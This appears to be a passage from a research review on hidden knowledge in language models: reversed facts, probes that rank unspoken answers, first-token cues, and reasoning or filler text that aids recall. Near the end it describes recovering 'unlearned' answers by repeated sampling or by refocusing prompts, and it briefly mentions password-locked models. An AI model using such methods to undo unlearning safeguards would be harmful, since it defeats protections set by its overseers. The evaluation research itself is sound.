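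The same habit would explain the last two rows. Models that had learned a fact with the description first could usually supply the name in free text, but scored near chance when they had to pick it from four options. Seeing the options seems to have led them to start from a name, and they couldn't recall these facts in that direction. In one case the model wrote that a wrong candidate had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, then chose that candidate. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three did not help, and neither did practice on multiple-choice questions about other people.

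Four-option questions, like free-text ones, can underestimate what a model knows. An evaluator who relied on multiple choice would have concluded that these models knew nothing about people whose names they could supply almost perfectly.

### One shared fact or two

Training in both directions can cure the reversal curse, but Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little sign that the model then stores a single fact it can recall from either end. They compared two ways of training a model to fill in hidden words. In BERT-style training, the model sees the text on both sides of a gap. In the other method, an ordinary left-to-right model sees a sentence with gaps and then predicts the complete sentence.

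Both methods produced correct reversed answers, though the results varied widely. On the invented celebrities, the BERT-style model scored 86% and the left-to-right model 45%. The researchers then repeated the training without hiding A, the answer to the reversed question. A still appeared beside B in every example, but reversed accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where this test was possible.

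In another test, a BERT-style model was trained on examples that all contained B, but it never had to predict B. Afterwards it could not complete "A is B", even in the original order. Apparently, having a word as context was not enough for the model to learn to produce it.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal activations as they recalled a fact in each direction. The two sets of activations were not unusually similar, as they should have been if both directions drew on one shared fact. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier could not tell whether a change in activations came from reversing a fact or from switching to an unrelated one. In the BERT-style model, the classifier confused reversals mainly with other facts about the same entity.

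The researchers conclude that the models probably stored two separate entries, one for each direction. The training experiments support this more strongly than the activation comparisons, which covered only 20 facts and used methods that detect only linear relationships. Those methods could have missed a nonlinear link between the two entries.

### Whether the reversed fact is hidden knowledge

A model that knows what Hawthorne composed clearly stores the fact, so a test that asks only for the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* underrates it. The information is also enough to answer the reversed question, provided that someone supplies candidates. Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and the model gives the description a probability of 0.2 after the right name and 0.0001 after each of the others. Applying the rule of probability that the model itself doesn't follow,

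P(right name | description) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 29 × 0.0001) ≈ 99%

These numbers are made up, but Lin and colleagues' models did something similar when choosing among four names. They did this without further training, so by this measure the knowledge was hidden.

When the reversed question is asked without candidate answers, the model may have no hidden knowledge to elicit. It gave the right name no higher probability than a random one, so the right name wasn't a close second. Training on other facts doesn't seem to help either. Deeb and Roger recovered some unlearned facts by retraining models on others, because one obstacle blocked them all. Coda-Forno and colleagues' largest dataset allows much the same test for reversals. The model saw both directions of nearly 20,000 facts and only one direction of 200. With ordinary next-token training, it learned almost none of the 200 missing reversals.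 If a shared obstacle had been hiding them, so many examples should have removed it.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on text about 100 invented couples. The text stated, for example, that the name of Alice's husband was Bob. It also included two kinds of near-tautology, that the wife of Alice's husband was Alice and that Bob's name was Bob, but it never named Alice as Bob's wife. The model still correctly answered about half of the questions asking who a husband's wife was, compared with almost none when it was trained only on the statements naming each wife's husband.

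Ma and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer model trained only on forward facts gives the correct reversed answer the same probability as the other candidates, and that adding statements of identity makes the correct answer more likely than the rest. Their theory also fits the flat probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured.

The method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single-token number but 10% when names were three tokens long, and the simpler statement that Alice's name was Alice did not work. It is also unclear whether the tautologies elicited knowledge the model already had, because it learned them together with the forward facts and they may have changed how it stored those facts. A better test would teach the forward facts first, then add tautologies about other couples only. If the model could then answer reversed questions about the original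 couples, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger.

### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

Most of the 0% scores come from facts that a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning, always in one order. But Golovneva and colleagues' biography models learned the facts during pretraining, and without reverse training they also scored 0% when asked for a full name. The training stage matters less than whether the training text contains both orders. Well-known facts usually appear many times in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately and seem to have no reversal curse.

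Models are more likely to recall a fact in only one direction if it is rare. Golovneva and colleagues point out that many facts appear only a few times even in enormous datasets, and a fact that appears once appears in only one order. Web pages about Tom Cruise may mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few pages about her mention him. This would explain why GPT-4 could reverse some of the celebrity pairs and not others. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) still found a gap in GPT-5. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored Wikipedia facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse.

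Golovneva and colleagues also tried reverse training during pretraining, on models with 1.4 billion parameters. An ordinary model named the celebrity 0.9% of the time when given the parent's name. A model trained with the same amount of compute on half as much text, but in both directions, did so 3.6% of the time. Both scores are very low because the models were small, but the gain suggests that word order limits what models learn from real text as well as from invented sentences.

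A wrong answer to a reversed question about a pretrained fact is therefore hard to interpret. The model may never have learned the fact in that direction, or may have learned it too weakly to produce the answer without help. Evaluators can at least avoid mistaking either problem for complete ignorance by asking about each fact in both directions and, where possible, comparing the log-probability of the correct answer with those of comparable wrong ones. More sampling won't help if the correct answer is no more likely than the others. If it is clearly more likely, the model has some knowledge of the reversed fact that its written answer didn't show.

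## Correct answers that a model ranks first but never generates

Log-probabilities can reveal a right answer that was nearly as likely as the one the model gave, but some right answers have almost no chance of being generated. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied questions that open-weight models got wrong 1,000 times in a row. When the researchers supplied the right answer, a probe reading the model's activations sometimes ranked it above every wrong answer the model had given.

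### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Instead of judging a model by a single written answer, Gekhman and colleagues collect many plausible answers to a question, score each one, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all correct–incorrect pairs

Ties count as failures. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, so a K of 0.6 is only slightly better than chance. The stricter K* is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair and 0 otherwise.

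K depends on how the answers are scored, and the researchers compared four methods:

- The probability of the answer is the chance that the model would write exactly that text.
- The length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- P(True) is the probability that the model judges a proposed answer correct when asked whether it is correct or incorrect.
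- The probe is a linear classifier that reads the model's activations after the question and a proposed answer, then estimates whether the answer is correct.

The first three methods are external, meaning they use only the probabilities the model outputs. The probe is internal. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal method gives a significantly higher average K than any external one. By this definition, knowledge that P(True) detects is not hidden, even if the model never writes the answer.

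One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table shows the scores for Google's Gemma-2-9B.

| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
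| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four incorrect ones make eight pairs. By probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length lifts "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so one more pair is wrong. P(True) does much better, but it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group" and puts "Volvo" below both "BMW" and "BMW Group". Only the probe gets every pair right, and the knowledge is in the order of its scores. All of them are below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected all six answers.

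In 1,000 samples, Gemma wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses". A model probably generates an answer missing from that many samples less than about 0.3% of the time. Sampling can't show how much less often, but the log-probability can. A length-normalised probability of 0.001 over at least two tokens means the whole answer has a chance of less than one in 400,000.

### What 1,000 samples missed

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author. They chose these types of question because each question has one specific answer that is hard to guess.

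For each question, the researchers took the model's greedy answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the true answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of questions. A larger language model marked the answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was over 99% accurate, although most answers were easy to mark. It was less reliable on questions about manufacturers, where about 9% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These errors matter most for K*, because a single wrong label can flip it.

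The probe had the highest average K for all three models on all four relations. It beat the best external method by an average of 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative differences in K, not shares of facts, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40%.

P(True) was always the best external method. The two methods based on the probability of writing the answer revealed much less, partly because the test was designed so that the incorrect candidates were answers the model had written. A correct answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples will almost inevitably be less probable than most of them. The gap between P(True) and the probe is therefore more informative, and for Llama it was small.

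On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The probe ranked the true answer first on 9% of all questions even though the model never generated it. The figure is 7.2% under a stricter count, which includes only questions where no correct answer appeared in any wording, the true answer had a probability below 1%, and K* was 1.

If the 9% all come from the questions with no correct sample, the probe ranked the correct answer first on about one in six of them. On the spouse questions, which seem to have had more than 200 distinct wrong answers each, a random ranking would do so less than once in 200 questions.

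### How much accuracy a better choice can add

To test whether this knowledge is useful, the researchers used various methods to pick one of the 1,000 samples and measured how often each method's pick was correct. The table shows the results averaged across the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The most frequent sample | 22.0% |
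| The most probable sample | 22.3% |
| The sample the probe ranked first | 23.7% |
| The same, with the true answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| A correct sample whenever there was one | 44.3% |

In practice, scores in this experiment could rise by only 2.5 points, from 21.2% to 23.7%. The 32.0% score measures what the models could recognise, but reaching it requires already having the answer. Unfortunately, the comparison omits P(True), which would be the easiest of the stronger methods to use because it needs no access to a model's activations.

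The last row shows the opposite problem. The models wrote a correct answer at least once on 44.3% of the questions, but on nearly half of those the probe ranked a wrong answer first. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct samples were guesses. Repeated sampling can therefore miss answers that a model would rank first, and it can also turn up answers that the model reached by luck.

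### Could the probe have learned the facts?

The probe probably found the answers in the activations rather than learning them during its own training. Its 2,000 training questions were about other facts, and knowing whom one person married doesn't help predict whom another person married. Training on a question about one spouse could teach the probe the answer to a question about the other, so the researchers also made sure that no one asked about in one set's spouse questions was an answer in the other set. Halving the number of training questions barely changed the results.

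A more plausible worry is that the probe learned a shortcut. It might have learned which answers sound likely, so the researchers took the wrong answers for training from the model's own samples. It might also have learned whether the model knows a subject, so they trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding, pairing each right answer with a wrong one. They did not test whether this precaution made a difference. But the way K is calculated should also limit the effect somewhat, because general confidence about a question would raise the scores of all its candidate answers together and leave their order unchanged.

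Earlier research on probes was more vulnerable to such shortcuts. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) criticises tests that used unrealistic false statements, which are easier to tell from true ones than a model's own mistakes are.

Probes can also pick up information that has little to do with one model's knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on other models' activations did about as well as probes on the model's own, largely because the models got the same factual questions right or wrong about 80% of the time. On questions that one model got right and another got wrong, probes on a model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. A check on Qwen3-32B found the same overall pattern.

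Much of what those probes detected was probably question difficulty, which can't affect K. The candidate answers alone could still help a probe, for example if it favours companies that make many products. A probe given the answers without the question would measure this, but Gekhman and colleagues report no such control. The effect was large in a different task, from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli's *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. A probe on Qwen3-0.6B ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time with the premises and 82% of the time without them.

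Villuri and colleagues also question how hidden such knowledge is. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 conclusions, half of them invalid, so its accuracy was 50%. But the gap between its logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time. Moving the threshold for a "yes" raised accuracy to 81% without access to the activations. At eight billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the logits almost disappeared, with the probe at 98.9% and the logits at 98.0%.

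A badly placed threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores. That criticism also came from a logical reasoning task, not a recall task. But the broader criticism applies, because by definition no external method can reveal hidden knowledge, and Gekhman and colleagues tried only three. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions and the external methods weren't trained at all, so a better external method might close some of the gap.

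The choice of probe matters too. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) took questions that eight models had failed and used three methods to look for the first token of the right answer in the models' middle layers. A trained probe ranked that token above the first tokens of similar wrong answers in 27% to 31% of failures. The same kind of probe trained on random labels did so in only 10% to 15%, so the activations did contain information about the answers. Yet all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the evidence that a model has some hidden knowledge is stronger than the evidence that it knows any particular fact.

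### Recognising an answer without being able to produce it

Even a perfect probe would only show that a model can recognise the answer. The reversal curse is one possible reason the model can't produce it. A model that learned who wrote a book only from text that names the writer first may need someone to propose the name, and the probe reads the model's activations after the name has been proposed. Nobody has tested how much of the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out* arose this way, but the reversal curse could affect its questions about authors, spouses, labels and manufacturers.

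Whether this counts as knowledge depends partly on the definition. The model must have stored something about the fact, since it could not otherwise rank the right name above hundreds of others so often. A user might be able to retrieve it with a list of candidates, but not by asking an open question.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in another paper with the main title *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested recognition without a probe. They started each model's answer with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. Across 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. Starting with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

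Supplying the correct first token also gives away information about the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris without knowing it. Sok and colleagues therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as two about host cities, and tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with that of its partner's answer. They matched the pairs so that the model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability. If the correct token only narrowed down the guesses, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. In four models, including Llama-3.1-70B, it continued the correct token more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% expected by chance.

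That modest advantage was not enough for the model to find the answer unaided. When the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters, it produced a correct candidate for two-thirds of the questions, but it was usually more confident in the wrong first character it chose on its own.

A correct first token also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final activations to favour the correct first token, which then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer was then correct in only 30% to 38%. Calderon and colleagues see this kind of hidden knowledge as a problem of recall that depends on context.

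### Right answers among the most likely tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that correct answers are often among a model's most probable tokens even when the model writes something else or says it is unsure.

For each wrong answer a model gave, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the right one. The total was at least 20% in 16% of wrong answers from the smallest model they tested, which had 0.8 billion parameters, and in 47% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. At 20%, ten samples would include at least one correct start about 89% of the time, so these correct answers are far easier to find than the ones in *Inside-Out*.

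In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" could each begin an accepted version of the name, and together they had about half of the probability. But "Mos" had 31%, more than any one of them, so greedy decoding chose it. In large chat models, it was more common for one token to hold nearly all of the right answer's probability and for a wrong token to be more probable.

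The 47% figure overstates how often the model had the answer. In about four out of five of these cases, it chose a correct first token and then went wrong, for example by writing "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had identified the economist. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a wrong first token despite giving a correct one substantial probability, made up 3% to 10% of wrong answers.

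### Unlearned answers under repeated sampling

Less likely answers also matter when testing whether a model has unlearned something. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most tests of unlearning use greedy decoding, and argues that answers which seem forgotten can return with repeated sampling. An answer with a probability of 1% would probably appear at least once in 200 samples. Once the model samples the first sensitive token, the rest of the answer can become much more likely, as it did when Sok and colleagues supplied the first token.

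A small change to the prompt can recover more. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, identified the words in each question that had most influenced the original model's correct answer. They then told the unlearned model to focus on those words, without changing its weights or using sampling. Across six unlearning methods, this recovered an average of 51% of the forgotten answers about news articles and 31% of those about the Harry Potter books. A baseline that appears to have relied on sampling recovered 34% and 15%.

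These figures probably overstate the model's knowledge somewhat, because the researchers tried several combinations of words for each question, which gave the model extra chances to guess. The method also needs the original model to identify the right words. But the added instructions only repeated words from the question, so they did not supply the answers.

### Tests on larger models

Gekhman and colleagues tested no model larger than nine billion parameters, because sampling, marking and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computing. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on a much larger model, but several later studies have tested parts of the claim.

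Two of them suggest that the gap between probes and answers narrows as models grow. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public, which made it possible to check which facts the data contained. On facts about things that occurred only once in the data, probes separated right from wrong 84% of the time, while the models answered 54% of multiple-choice questions correctly. These percentages measure different things, so their difference is not a count of hidden facts. On facts found in web data generally, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70% and its probe 83%, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 80% and its probe 78%.

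Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found a similar trend on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-32B, the probe's accuracy rose by about 10 points, and the accuracy of the model's own answers rose by about 23. A gap of 9.6% remained in the larger model.

A narrowing gap is compatible with the first-token experiments, in which supplying the correct first token fixed 40% to 50% of errors in all but the three weakest models. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but about the same share could be fixed this way.

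The most useful result for evaluators comes from an experiment that recovered answers without supplying any part of them. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for short correct answers, then tested them only on facts that were not in the reinforcement learning data. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 34.6% to 49.6%.

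Some correct answers did not appear in any of 128 samples before training. After training, the models gave 6% to 13% of these as their greedy answer. Absence from 128 samples rules out only probabilities above about 2%, so it is weaker evidence than absence from 1,000. With 256 samples, the untrained models produced nearly as many correct answers as the trained ones, which suggests that training mostly raised the probability of answers the models could already generate.

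If so, these models had room to score about 15 points higher on Natural Questions, far more than the 2.5 points that the probe gained in *Inside-Out*. Some of the improvement may have come from better guessing, or from learning what form of answer the test expects. Yang and colleagues could have measured this by running the same training on a model that had never learned the facts, but they did not. Gains were smaller, at 5 to 8 points, on PopQA, which, like *Inside-Out*, draws on simple facts about named things. Training made almost no difference on SimpleQA, a harder set on which the models were right only about 4% to 5% of the time. That fits Greenblatt and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning failed on password-locked models if the model almost never produced a good answer to reward.

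## Frontier models that store a fact but need context or reasoning to recall it

Probes require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. Calderon and colleagues instead looked for stored knowledge by asking about each fact in several ways. If a model can complete a sentence from a Wikipedia article but can't answer a plain question about the same fact, it has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it. They reported in February 2026 that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts but, without reasoning, failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

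### Ten questions about each fact

The researchers built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. Each fact connects two things, such as a band and its bassist. For example, the article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of Friends Again formed it with the bassist Bobby Paterson. WikiProfile has ten questions about this fact:

- Two supply the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. One asks the model to continue the text, and the other asks for the bassist's name.
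- Four leave out the article. Two of them ask for the bassist, in different words, and two give Paterson's name and ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of the questions without the article.

Each model answered every question eight times and passed it if more than half of its gradable answers were right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two questions asked with the article, and as known if it passes all four free-text questions asked without it. The researchers kept reasoning off when they tested encoding, so that a model couldn't work out the answer in writing, but tested knowledge both with and without reasoning. The 13 models produced about 4.5 million answers.

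The table shows the results for seven of the models, as shares of all the facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.4% | 13.0% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
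| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With reasoning, these shares fell to 11% and 12%.

Larger models in the Gemma 3 family seem to store more facts and also recall a larger share of them. Without reasoning, the smallest Gemma recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest recalled about 47%. Calderon and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger models store more facts but don't necessarily recall them better. Recall failures did grow as a share of all facts, because the larger model had encoded so many more.

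### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were most common for obscure facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. The other leading models showed the same pattern.

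Calderon and colleagues argue that leading models have learned most rare facts but fail to recall them, whereas researchers have usually taken poor performance on such facts as a sign that models never learned them. One plausible reason for the failure is that a rare fact appears in few documents, so the model has seen it in only a few contexts and needs a similar context to recall it.

Recall depends partly on word order. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions kept the article's order, but 74% when they reversed it. In multiple choice, none of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions, and nine did better.

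Calderon and colleagues see this as evidence that the models store the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. However, a model that sees four band names may need only the direction it learned, because it can recall each band's members. Lin and colleagues' models seem to have done this with invented people.

Reversed questions also account for about half of GPT-5's recall failures. It failed at least one of the four questions on about 35% of the facts it had encoded. That figure would be 17% if only the two questions in the article's order counted.

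### How the definitions widen the gap

The standard for knowing a fact is much stricter than the standard for encoding it. A model needs one success in two attempts to encode a fact and four in four to know it. If it passes each question independently with probability *p*,

P(encoded) = 1 − (1 − *p*)²

P(known) = *p*⁴

If a model had a 95% chance of passing each question, with or without the article, 99.8% of facts would count as encoded but only 81% as known, a gap of 18 points.

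A model that passed 89% of the questions would encode 98.8% of the facts and know 63%, close to GPT-5's actual 95.3% and 61.8%. The same arithmetic could produce much of the difference between rare and popular facts. If a model passed 96% of questions about popular facts and 89% of questions about rare ones, encoding would differ by only one point but knowledge by 22 (85% against 63%). A small gap in encoding and a large one in recall are therefore weak evidence that the model stores rare facts almost as well as popular ones.

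Independence is an extreme assumption, though, because a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others. The more strongly the results are correlated, the smaller the artificial gap becomes, and the gap would vanish if a model always passed or failed all the questions about a fact together.

When Calderon and colleagues required practically every answer to a question to be right, instead of more than half, the leading models still counted as encoding nearly all the facts. They also found no significant difference in success rates between wordings that stayed close to the article and more natural ones. But a model could have similar success rates on both wordings while getting different facts right in each, and the four-in-four rule would penalise it for that.

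A fairer comparison would use the same question with and without the article's text before it, since each version needs only one pass. GPT-5 passed both of the ordinary questions on 83% of the encoded facts, so the missing text can explain failures on at most the other 17%. That is still a substantial amount of hidden knowledge, but it is half the headline figure.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

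A passage may also help a model infer an answer it hasn't stored. The text before Paterson's name gives the band's city, the year it formed and three of its members. A model that only loosely associated Paterson with Glasgow musicians of the 1980s might produce his name from these details and be counted as having encoded the fact.

The researchers tried to exclude answers that were easy to guess. For instance, their instructions reject "South Africa" as the end of a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg, because someone who had never heard of the airline could complete the sentence. Of 33,709 candidates, 12,031 passed this stage. The researchers then took a balanced sample of 5,000, and later checks cut that to the final 2,150. Gemma 3 1B's low score also shows that basic language skills weren't enough to complete most of the passages. But larger models are better at inference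 as well as more knowledgeable, so we can't tell from that score how many answers GPT-5 inferred.

Researchers could test this by writing similar passages about events after a model's training data ended. The model can't have stored those facts, so its success rate would measure how often it can work out the answer from the passage alone.

Experiments with a much smaller cue suggest that inference isn't the whole explanation. Sok and colleagues gave a model only the first token of the correct answer. The model could also solve most of the questions this corrected through its own sampled reasoning, without being given any part of the answer. The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the model had ranked that token second to fifth, but under a third when it had ranked the token below the top thousand.

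Even if the model has stored the fact, completing a passage with it doesn't show that the model could recall it when asked a question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that the same fact depends on different weights in different tasks. If so, a model may store what it needs to finish the sentence about Love and Money without storing what it needs to answer a question about the band. Calling this a recall failure assumes that both tasks use the same stored fact.

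### Why reasoning might help with a simple fact

In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Why reasoning helps a model recall a fact such as a bassist's name is less obvious than why it helps in mathematics, where each step builds on the one before.

Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on the others, which reduced the gap from nine points to two.

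Calderon and colleagues consider three possible explanations for why reasoning helps. Reasoning might make a model's answers more varied, so that it gives the right one more often. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. For example, a model that didn't know where Oasis played their first show could infer that it was at the Boardwalk by recalling that the band came from Manchester and that the club hosted new bands there. Or reasoning might help the model recall the fact itself.

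In models trained to reason, reasoning raised the chance of getting at least one of eight answers right and also made the models right nearly every time. More varied answers would produce only the first effect, so they can't explain most of the gains.

Inference is harder to rule out. Models recovered few of the facts they hadn't encoded, which seems to count against inference, since it doesn't require the fact itself. But a model that never learned where Oasis first played may also lack the facts it would need to work it out. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this and prefer the recall explanation because the questions don't require several steps.

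The researchers also don't subtract from the 40% to 65% the facts that a model recalled without reasoning but not with it. They describe the resulting overestimate of performance with reasoning as slight.

Reasoning helped less in models that weren't specially trained for it. The researchers prompted the Gemma 3 models and GPT-4.1 to reason step by step. This made the Gemma models more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to be right consistently, as would happen if their answers became more varied. GPT-4.1 improved modestly on both measures. The models differ in many other ways, so it isn't certain that the training made the difference.

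### Reaching answers that sampling misses

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied three models that can run with or without reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 hard factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 simpler ones from EntityQuestions, the latter on the same four topics as *Inside-Out*. They compared pass@k, the chance of at least one right answer in *k* samples, with reasoning on and off for *k* up to 100.

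Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets of questions, and the advantage often grew as *k* increased. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k at some values of *k*. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers more likely, a model without it should have caught up after enough samples. In Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, by contrast, untrained models nearly matched the trained ones when they could sample 256 answers.

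Some of the advantage at high *k* may come from guessing. If a question asks for a year and reasoning leads the model to try more years, pass@100 will rise even if the model recalls nothing new. Guessing is less of a problem for EntityQuestions, because the researchers chose topics with many possible answers.

The gains from reasoning don't seem to come from breaking complicated questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and reasoning didn't detectably help more on the complicated ones. With so few complicated questions, however, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

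### Meaningless text that improves recall

Gekhman and colleagues tested how much the content of the reasoning mattered. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer.

| Set-up | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Reasoning replaced with filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
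| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from slightly smaller sets of 975 and 961 questions, so it isn't exactly comparable. Still, filler seems to have produced most of the gain in single-answer accuracy. Filler fell further behind ordinary reasoning on the researchers' summary measure, an average of the relative gains in pass@k that gives more weight to large values of *k*.

The filler result is strong evidence that the model already had the knowledge. A Wikipedia passage could help a model infer an answer, and fine-tuning could teach it one, but "Let me think" contains no information about any of the questions.

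To test whether reasoning mode alone explained the improvement, the researchers included the filler sentence only once. The model did worse than with the full-length filler, so the length of the text mattered as well as the mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew as the filler lengthened to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

Extra tokens probably help because they let the model do more computation before it answers. A model processes every token through all its layers, and later tokens can draw on the results from earlier ones. Without reasoning, the model must start its answer as soon as it has read the question. Filler lets it continue processing the question at hundreds of additional positions, although it can't write down intermediate results.

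Other experiments have found similar effects outside factual recall. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51% when the model had to answer without written reasoning. Models released before 2024 did not benefit from filler. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler improved accuracy across several tasks and models, but the gains again levelled off and then shrank when the filler was very long.

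### Related facts as cues

When Gekhman and colleagues read the model's reasoning, they found few logical steps. The model mostly listed possible answers, described searches to run (though it had no search tool) and recalled related facts. The researchers suspected that these facts acted as cues for recalling the answer.

To test this, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They gave the remaining list to the same model with reasoning off, and the model did much better than it did with filler of about the same length. It did better still when they put the list where its reasoning would normally go, and on EntityQuestions it matched ordinary reasoning with far less text.

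When asked to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly with reasoning off when the researchers supplied the list without the tenth king. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

The main risk in this experiment is that the facts still reveal the answer. The filter removed statements that linked the answer to the question, but it allowed the answer to appear in other facts, which could suggest it to the model. A stricter filter removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts helped less than the original list, but still clearly more than filler.

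The facts came from the model itself, so supplying them didn't add outside knowledge. But an examiner without the model's reasoning would have to find suitable cues elsewhere, and might choose ones that teach part of the answer, making the question unfair.

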